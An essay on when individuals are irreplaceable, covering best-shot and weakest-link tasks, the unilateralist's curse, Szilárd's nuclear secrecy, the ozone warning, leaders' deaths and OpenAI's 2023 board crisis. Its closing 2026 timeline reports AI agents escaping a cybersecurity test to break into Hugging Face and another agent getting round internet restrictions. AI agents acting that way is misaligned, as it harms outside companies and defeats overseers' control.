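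All this depends on Kremer's assumption that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot stand in for a good one. Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Research often allows something similar, because several people can attempt the same problem and keep whichever answer works.

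Suppose the other four tasks are still at 0.9, but four people attempt the fifth independently, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and anyone can tell when an answer is right. The chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Replacing one of the four with someone whose chance is 0.9 raises output by only 0.033, an eighth of the gain in the first row of the table. So an ecosystem makes exceptional people more valuable when it is strong in the tasks around theirs, but less valuable when it has others who can do the same task well. The word "ecosystem" covers both kinds of strength, which is probably why people can look at the same thriving field and draw opposite conclusions about how much its exceptional people matter.

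GCHQ's cryptographers were strong in one task and weak in another, since secrecy kept the quality of the publishing task near zero.

### Best shots and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual efforts can combine. In a summation task, such as cutting carbon emissions, only the total matters. A best-shot task is done as soon as one participant succeeds. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries firing at one incoming warhead. A weakest-link task fails as soon as one participant fails. If each citizen of an island builds one section of a sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest section. Scott Barrett, another economist, later sorted global problems in a similar way. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but smallpox remained a threat to every country until the last one eliminated it.

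Suppose that 50 groups each have an independent 2% chance of succeeding at a best-shot task, such as finding a cure. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If each group instead has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, such as letting a dangerous virus escape, the chance of at least one disaster is also 64%. A large and diverse field makes both success and disaster more likely, and the same groups are often involved in both.

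How much an outlier matters depends on the kind of task. If one of the 50 groups has a 30% chance of finding the cure instead of 2%, the overall chance rises from 64% to 74%, whereas a group with no chance would lower it only to 63%. For disasters, a careless group with a 30% risk raises the total risk to 74%, while a perfectly safe group lowers it only to 63%. An exceptionally careful person can do much more by changing how everyone else works, since halving the risk in all 50 groups would reduce the chance of a disaster to just under 40%.

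Inventing a transformative technology is usually closer to a best-shot task, while using it safely is often closer to a weakest-link task. A safety method can involve both kinds of task, since a single group can invent it but everyone may have to adopt it.

The 64% also depends on the groups being independent. If they all use the same theory and succeed or fail together, 50 groups have the same 2% chance as one. If half of each group's 2% comes from a shared cause and half from its own work, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Shared assumptions therefore only lower the chance of discovery. For disasters, they lower the chance that any group fails but raise the chance that all of them fail at once. An average of one group in 50 fails whether the risks are independent or fully shared. But when the risks are fully shared, that average comes from a 2% chance that all 50 fail,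 which may be much worse if the world can contain one accident but not fifty.

### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such steps happen too often even if everybody means well. Each person estimates the value of the step with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore determines whether the step is taken, and the more people there are, the more likely that person is to be badly wrong.

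Suppose a step has a true value of −1, and people's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a probability p of about 16% of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile. With N people, the chance that somebody takes it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This comes to 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm and provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits at the time. Austin is an eventful man in Hook's sense, because what he did required no unusual talent.

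He may also have been replaceable. If 20 people could each have taken such a step, with the chances above, and one had died young, there would still have been a 96% chance that one of the other 19 would have taken it. So where many people can act, removing the one who did would rarely have helped, but a rule that bound all of them might have.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it is blocked.

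Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their information, holding a vote or deferring to an existing institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA until after a conference on the risks at Asilomar the following year. A person who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse by imagining that all of them have judged the step to be a mistake, because one person's decision makes a difference only in that case.

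Correlated errors reduce both the risk that someone in a group takes a harmful step and the benefit of a majority vote. With five people and independent errors, the chance that at least one takes the step is 58%. It falls to about 41% if the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, and to 16%, the same as for one person, if they all make the same error. A majority vote reduces the 58% to 3%, but it leaves the 16% unchanged because people who all make the same error vote the same way.

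The main objection is that, historically, acting alone seems to have turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked a classified history of the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would presumably have kept secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier thinkers may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them towards the right level of independence.

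A better answer is that agreement is weaker evidence when people's judgments are correlated. Ellsberg's colleagues had similar careers, worked for the same employers and knew the same secrets, so their agreement was probably much weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent judges. In such a group, a lone dissenter may be the only person with a different source of error. A would-be dissenter should therefore ask why the others agree, as well as how many do.

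### Do researchers' contributions add up?

Two people's contributions can be worth much more together than the sum of their separate values, as in the O-ring model. They can also be worth less, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined improvements to language models. Multiplying the gains they had measured one at a time predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combination gave only 7.9-fold, apparently because some of the improvements solved the same problem. Data and model design seem to overlap much less, since Patel and Han found that adding the separate effects of each explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

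Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argued in 2023 that researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, do not "stack". If they did, four times as many good researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he said, each able newcomer with a vision of how to solve the problem pursues a new direction and does little to speed up anyone else. As a crude model, he supposed that every such vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. The problem would then be solved 30 years after the first person started, however many others joined.

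Several readers replied that parallel directions are useful because nobody knows which of them will work. Suppose each direction has an independent 5% chance of success within ten years. One direction gives a 5% chance of at least one success, ten give 40%, and fifty give 92%. In Soares's model, all three probabilities are zero. Both sides treat alignment as a best-shot task, so they disagree about how much the time to success varies between directions. Soares accepted that much of this exploration was healthy. He thought the space of possible approaches was very large and people with a promising intuition about it were rare, so each new such person would probably suggest a new direction.

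The best result improves almost in proportion to the number of researchers only if the tails are extremely heavy, not for heavy-tailed results in general, as one reader suggested. With a Pareto distribution, the expected best of n results grows roughly as n^(1/α), so doubling the number of researchers improves it by 82% when α is 1.16, by 41% when α is 2 and by 26% when α is 3. However heavy the tails, adding researchers can't shorten work that takes a fixed number of years. The 92% is also too high if the fifty directions share an assumption that may be false. If there is a 50% chance that such an error makes them all fail, recruiting more researchers can't raise the chance of success above 50%.

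Others thought contributions failed to build on one another partly because of the field's culture. Academic journals reject papers that ignore earlier work, whereas much alignment research appears on internet forums, where readers enjoy new ideas and nobody has to review the literature. One critic thought the field could have understood predictive systems several years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston instead of reinventing it. But another reader saw pressure to conform, and wrote that most newcomers believed, correctly, that they had to fit into somebody else's idea of the field to get paid.

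Both could be true if established researchers invent freely while newcomers have to follow. But these are impressions from people inside a small field, and nobody seems to have counted how often work in one research direction uses results from another. The burden of knowledge suggests an explanation less critical of the field. When a field is young, there is little to learn before starting, so an able person can begin alone, and there may not yet be much worth building on.

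If Soares is right, the founder of a direction is nearly irreplaceable within it because nobody else shares the vision, but losing that founder may barely affect the field as a whole. If fifty directions each have an independent 5% chance of success, losing one lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 92.3% to 91.9%. With only three directions, the chance falls from 14% to 10%. The number of directions therefore matters as much as the talent of any founder, which is relevant to whether a field should recruit widely or narrowly.

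## People who saw a danger early

Someone who foresees a danger may have only a prediction, whereas the founder of a research direction has research to show. They may also have no authority over the people who could act on the prediction. The physicist Leo Szilárd foresaw nuclear weapons in 1933, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. All three were right about the danger, and none of them had power over a government or a company. But Szilárd's first campaign to keep the crucial physics secret failed within months, while governments eventually phased out CFCs.

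### What they saw

Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for England, realised that if a neutron struck a nucleus and released two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus. After about 80 doublings, such a chain reaction would have reached every atom in a kilogram of uranium. He took out a patent in 1934, although he didn't yet know of an element that would work. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 Szilárd proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to call this premature until it was too late. Britain's leading physicists suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent. They also thought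 his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

Katja Grace investigated Leó Szilárd's record in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions. Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce a bomb, and that the bomb could matter in the conflict with Germany. It is unclear whether he meant his chain reaction patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

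Molina and Rowland asked what eventually happens to CFCs, which manufacturers valued because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. The two chemists concluded that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

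ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Molina and Rowland published this in June 1974, and later that year they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hairspray.

### Who else was close

Between 1933 and the end of 1938, only one person besides Leo Szilard is known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) reports that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the idea in 1934 and did little with it. Then chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Once the news spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week.

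Szilárd thought of the chain reaction more than five years ahead of other physicists, but nobody could use the idea yet, and he lost his lead as soon as they could. Removing him in 1934 would have made little difference to when physicists understood chain reactions. His concern about secrecy was rarer. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the early efforts to restrict publication and get government support largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists around him. Several of them had personal reasons to fear Hitler.

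Several people also had parts of the ozone argument before 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs at less than one part in a billion, and on a voyage in 1971 and 1972 he found them in the air all the way to the Antarctic. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a repeating cycle much like the one above. In 1973 the American scientists Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out that chlorine would do the same, but they were considering chlorine from volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle.

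Molina and Rowland connected the gas Lovelock had measured with a reaction like the ones the others had described. Lovelock himself had written in 1973 that the traces of CFCs in the air posed no conceivable hazard, so the measurements alone weren't enough to reveal the danger. But by then specialists were studying chlorine in the stratosphere, and they would have had to look for its sources. They would probably have identified CFCs as one within a few years, rather than decades.

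In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole, an unexpected springtime collapse of ozone over Antarctica that they had measured from the ground. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but the scientists who ran it were still checking whether they were errors. Those scientists would probably have announced the hole within a year or so if the British team had not.

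### Joliot-Curie's refusal

A chain reaction in uranium was possible only if each fission released more than one new neutron. In early 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris about the danger of a bomb and said that a cable might follow if physicists agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilárd had given up, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

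The Columbia group had independently found the same thing, and the two groups were the only ones doing such an experiment. Fermi reluctantly agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted that it would work.

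Joliot-Curie refused. By Weart's account, Joliot-Curie believed in open science, needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, and expected copies to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken press release had also led his team to think the Washington group had already announced the main result. The plan seemed to come from two refugees on the margins of Columbia physics, and Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

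On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Secrecy could work only if every laboratory kept to it, because one published paper was enough to defeat it. Each laboratory's decision also depended on the others', since nobody wanted to lose credit for a discovery to a rival who published. Szilárd also had to describe the bomb to explain why physicists should keep quiet about it.

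Joliot-Curie's refusal probably brought the rival programmes forward by months rather than years. German physicists already knew about fission, and a chain reaction was by then an obvious possibility.

### How secrecy came to America

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding results on fission, but the Americans went on publishing. Szilárd tried to change this one scientist at a time. He held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. In May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. That element, later named plutonium, became the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

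Szilárd also asked the government's new uranium committee for help, and an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. They succeeded when someone in a suitable position took up the cause. The physicist Gregory Breit had learned of the problem through long conversations with Szilárd and his friend Eugene Wigner. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and had a seat in its research council. In June 1940 he became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. Within a few weeks he controlled what Americans published on the subject. Unlike when Joliot-Curie had refused, German troops were now overrunning France and the request came from the Academy.

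Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis draw a stronger lesson from Szilárd and his colleagues, who also failed to influence how America used the bomb. Reviewing their report in *Linkpost*, Langosco (2022) summarises their thesis as the claim that nobody can reliably affect decisions without being the person who makes them. Langosco is convinced only of a weaker version, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. Breit's success supports the weaker version, because Szilárd never controlled a journal but his arguments reached someone who could influence all of them.

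### Did secrecy keep Germany from using graphite?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that very pure carbon absorbs almost no neutrons. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the group, sided with Szilárd, and the value stayed secret.

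German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart therefore thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

But Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that anyone who needed it noticed. The British made the same mistake as the Germans and learned of it only when the Americans told them. So publication alone might not have corrected the German measurement, although a paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention than one by lesser-known physicists.

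Historians also disagree about whether the mistake affected the outcome. Ord writes that the Germans never discovered it. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that army officials learned that impurities had caused the bad result, but judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much when occupied Norway could supply heavy water. If Walker is right, the army would have learned little new from Fermi's number.

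German scientists had other problems too. Until February 1945 they mostly arranged their uranium in layers, whereas Szilárd had worked out in July 1939 that a lattice of separate lumps works better. And in 1942 Germany decided against building a bomb on an industrial scale. MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. If, for illustration, publication had a 30% chance of making Germany switch to graphite, and the switch had a 3% chance of leading to a German bomb, then Szilárd lowered the chance of a German bomb by 0.9 percentage points by keeping the number secret. A reduction of that size could easily justify making Fermi angry, even though it would be too small for historians to detect.

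### Hastening the bomb

Szilárd also helped speed up the technology he feared. In August 1939 he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. According to MIRI, the letter led to the uranium committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Popular accounts treat the letter as the start of the American project. Physics World's *Leo Szilard, the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, for example, describes it as eventually leading to the Manhattan Project.

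The spending figures are consistent with MIRI's account. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years after the committee began work, and $1.8 billion in the next three. In 1941 British scientists sent the Americans a report showing that a bomb was feasible, and the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, one of America's most influential physicists, who pressed the case in Washington. Oliphant had no American office either, but he had a finished analysis and took it to the right person.

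*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' mistaken belief in a race with Germany mainly sped up a dangerous technology. The belief was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had discovered fission and Germany had started a secret programme that April. It became less reasonable after 1942, but the Allies spied surprisingly little on the German project, so they had little chance to correct it. Szilárd could foresee what physics allowed, but not what the German government would decide.

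It is hard to know whether delaying a dangerous technology would do good or harm. The first atomic bombs were ready only days before the Americans used them in August 1945. A delay of a few months might have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or it might have led to an invasion of Japan. But Fermi had unknowingly split uranium in 1934, and if he had understood what he saw, several countries might have had the bomb by the early 1940s, possibly including Germany. According to Physics World, Szilárd was later glad not to have started his own search sooner, for much the same reason.

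### How the ozone warning reached people who could act

Molina and Rowland could tell everyone about the danger of CFCs, as scientists normally want to do with their findings. Protecting the ozone layer was also a summation task, meaning that every tonne of CFCs kept out of the air did some good, so one country's ban helped even if others did nothing.

After the 1974 warning, many North American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, and governments in the United States, Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands banned or discouraged their use. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) reports that world CFC production fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979. Other uses then grew, raising production to 1,170,000 tonnes by 1987. Without the warning, Velders and colleagues assume production would have grown by 3–7% a year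 from 1974, which would have brought it to about 1.3 to 2.2 million tonnes by 1987. So the warning helped before there was any treaty, but national action only slowed the growth in production.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), founded in 1972, began organising international work on the atmosphere in 1975. Its negotiations produced the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which set up a framework for later controls. Farman and his colleagues published their discovery of the ozone hole two months later, so diplomats already had a process for responding to it. The Montreal Protocol, which limited production of ozone-depleting chemicals, followed in September 1987.

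DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had the strongest reason to resist. In 1975 it advertised that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone, but it denied that such evidence existed. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new American regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it supported international limits, and in 1988 it promised to end production. The firm may have been responding to the science, to the threat of stricter American rules, or to the chance to sell replacements.

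Public pressure may have mattered less than people remember. Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that governments acted on ozone without much public awareness. He counts only about 20 stories on it in the *New York Times* in 1982, the busiest year in the period he examined. The consumer boycott had come several years earlier. If both accounts are right, the public helped win the first bans on sprays, but officials, scientists and companies were mainly responsible for the treaty.

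Stolarski, who had worked on chlorine before Molina and Rowland published, later told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to succeed so well. "I was pretty naive about the politics," he said.

### Five or ten years later

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates a "world avoided" in which nobody warns about CFCs or limits them, and production of ozone-destroying chemicals grows by 3% a year from 1974. The world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then, a fair-skinned person at midday in a northern summer burns in about five minutes instead of fifteen.

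This scenario is a poor measure of Molina and Rowland's counterfactual impact, because in it nobody reacts for 90 years, even as the damage becomes obvious. But it can give a rough idea of how much ozone a shorter delay would have destroyed. Newman and colleagues found that ozone falls roughly in proportion to the chlorine in the stratosphere (with bromine converted to an equivalent amount of chlorine). The natural level is about 1.2 parts per billion, and the simulated level in 2020 is 11.5. A 17% loss of ozone from an extra 10.3 parts per billion is about 1.7% for each extra part per billion.

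Chlorine peaked at about 4.3 parts per billion around 2002. Suppose the whole response, from the warning to the treaty, had come later, and the man-made part of that peak had kept growing in the meantime.

| Timing of the response | Peak chlorine, parts per billion | World ozone lost at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 4.3 | 5% |
| Five years later, with 3% growth a year | 4.8 | 6% |
| Five years later, with 7% growth | 5.5 | 7% |
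| Ten years later, with 3% growth | 5.4 | 7% |
| Ten years later, with 7% growth | 7.3 | 10% |

These figures are crude, and losses near the poles would have been much larger than the averages. The extra damage would also have lasted for decades. CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, stays in the air for about a century on average, so half of any extra amount would still be there 70 years later. Even so, a delay of five or ten years would have reduced the world's ozone by one to five percentage points, far less than the simulated collapse.

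Most of the value of the 1974 warning about CFCs depends on the chance that the response would otherwise have come decades later. That chance seems small. Even if no chemist had linked CFCs to ozone loss, instruments in Antarctica would have shown the ozone hole by the mid-1980s, and probably sooner, because there would have been more chlorine. But scientists would have had no explanation for it. They would have had to establish the chemistry, build models and begin negotiations from nothing, so a treaty within two years of the discovery would have been very unlikely.

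The world also wasted some of the time that Molina and Rowland's early warning gave it. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, examined what governments could have achieved from 1975 with mostly existing technology. Spray cans and similar products made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and North America had eliminated nearly all such uses by 1978. If other countries had done the same, and users had wasted less of the gases in other applications, the ozone layer would have been damaged less and recovered sooner. Willi and colleagues don't blame the governments of the time, because the science was uncertain and models did not predict noticeable losses until the mid-21st century. But the delay after 1974 was mostly political and industrial, and another early chemist would not have shortened it.

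### Evidence that a warning was irreplaceable

Szilárd's secrecy campaign does not look irreplaceable. Someone else would probably have stopped American publication in time, and German scientists probably would not have read and used the papers that were withheld. The British, French and German governments and their scientists adopted secrecy without him once they were at war, and the United States would almost certainly have done so when it entered the war in December 1941. His campaign therefore brought general censorship forward by at most 18 months, though it also kept a few important papers back before that. German wartime files might still change this assessment, for example if they showed that someone was searching the *Physical Review* for data on carbon.

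The best evidence of whether Molina and Rowland were replaceable would be the notebooks and grant applications of the groups studying chlorine in 1973 and 1974. If one of those groups was already listing industrial sources of chlorine, the two chemists were probably only months ahead. They would look much harder to replace if a group had considered CFCs as a source and dismissed them. The nearest known example is Lovelock's remark that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard", but he was measuring them, not studying stratospheric chlorine chemistry.

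## People who hold the decision

Gregory Breit was able to bring secrecy to American fission research because he chaired the right subcommittee. Szilárd knew everything Breit did about the danger. Breit was pivotal because of his position, like Hook's eventful man, whereas Molina and Rowland mattered because of something they had worked out.

Historians can test whether an insight was pivotal by looking for other people who were close to it. Somebody else would nearly always have filled a position, so the test there is how differently another plausible holder would have acted, and how far rules and rivals limited what any holder could do. A judge who imposes a mandatory ten-year prison sentence does what any other judge would have to do. A president who alone can order a nuclear strike has far more freedom, but is still not a keystone individual if everyone who might have won the election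 would have made the same choice.

### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, put both parts of this test into a model of economic growth. (Jones is the economist who later studied the burden of knowledge.) They assumed that each national leader has a fixed quality that raises or lowers growth. When one leader replaces another at random, the standard deviation of the resulting change in growth is:

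θσ√(2(1 − ρ))

Here θ is how strongly a leader's quality affects growth, σ is how much leaders differ in quality, and ρ is how closely successors resemble their predecessors. The result is zero if leaders don't affect growth (θ = 0) or if each successor is exactly like their predecessor (ρ = 1).

Voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so Jones and Olken looked only at leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 77 died in office from these causes, and 57 of the deaths were usable. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it, and asked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

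Growth changed more after leaders' deaths than chance would explain. Jones and Olken found nothing unusual when they repeated the test as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier. On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a death, as one would expect if good leaders die as often as bad ones. A leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, assuming that a leader's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's.

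The whole effect seemed to come from autocracies, where the figure was 2.1 points. There was no detectable effect in democracies, although two other ways of classifying governments gave faint signs of one. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and absent in the rest. It was also absent in the poorest countries, perhaps because a leader can do little through a state that barely works.

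Growth is so erratic that it is hard to measure any particular leader's effect from the same data. In these countries, growth varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the difference between two five-year averages would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points even if leaders had no influence. A random change of leader adds variation of only about 2.1 points. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death, and few historians doubt that his policies contributed to the difference, but most cases are much less clear. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. A donor or voter can therefore be confident that it matters who runs an autocracy but still be unable to tell which candidate would be better.

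Assassination attempts provide another test, because luck often decides whether they succeed. In 1939 a bomb went off in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful attempts with failed ones. According to Reason's *Kill Joy*, they examined 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Part of the difference for autocrats may come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives one has a reason to crack down.

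### The submarine and the satellite alarm

The best-known stories about one person preventing a nuclear war are about two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Neither led anything larger than a military unit.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. The political officer agreed. But Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the group of four submarines, was also aboard, so his consent was necessary too, and he refused.

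Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who described the captain's outburst decades later. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down after talking to the other two officers and decided to surface. Even he did not describe a formal vote. Arkhipov's 1997 account suggests the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired their guns nearby. Other veterans doubted that anyone came close to launching. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya, who compared their recollections in 2005, found they also disagreed about whether captains could use the torpedo without permission from Moscow.

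American ships forced two of the other submarines to the surface within the next few days. Each carried a nuclear torpedo, and neither fired it, even without Arkhipov on board. This suggests that most captains would have held back, though Savitsky may have been under more pressure than the others.

Arkhipov could still have mattered enormously. Suppose that without him there was a 5% chance of a launch, and that a launch had an even chance of starting a nuclear war. In that case he removed a 2.5% risk of nuclear war, even though there would probably have been no launch without him.

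Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the Americans were very bad. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he didn't trust the system. He was right. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

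Petrov has a good claim on the first part of the test. He later said that his colleagues were soldiers trained to follow orders, while he had a civilian education, and that another officer might have reported an attack. But he could not launch missiles himself. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a report would have led to a launch, because Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from ground radars, which would have detected nothing. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders told of an attack, with only minutes to decide, might well have retaliated.

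If Podvig is right, another officer in Petrov's place might have acted very differently without changing the outcome. On B-59, fewer checks remained after the officers' decision, so a different decision would have been harder to undo.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled the non-profit that owned the business, so it had the legal power to dismiss him and owed nothing to investors. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

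A different board would probably not have dismissed Altman, but these directors had so little real freedom that their decision hardly affected who ran the company. If anything, it backfired, because most of them lost their seats and he got his job back.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites the episode as evidence that technical staff have more power than chief executives. It reports an estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading AI model, so a mass departure could be fatal to a company. It concedes that no single employee may be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that others replace those who resign. The staff's power in 2023 was therefore like the funders' in the earlier example of a thinker and two funders, because OpenAI could have lost any one signatory with little effect but could not have withstood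 losing them all.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly favoured slowing down their own technology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's AI agents escape from a cybersecurity test and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reports smaller incidents of its own. |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks. |
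| By early September | Employees of leading AI companies publish an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic with a public warning. |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk agree with him the same day. |
| 14–15 September | President Trump has rejected a slowdown by the 14th. On the 15th Mark Zuckerberg implies that an industry-wide one is unnecessary, while noting that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. |
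| Late September | After another agent gets round internet restrictions, OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models. |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay at Anthropic. OpenAI calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people. |

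In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

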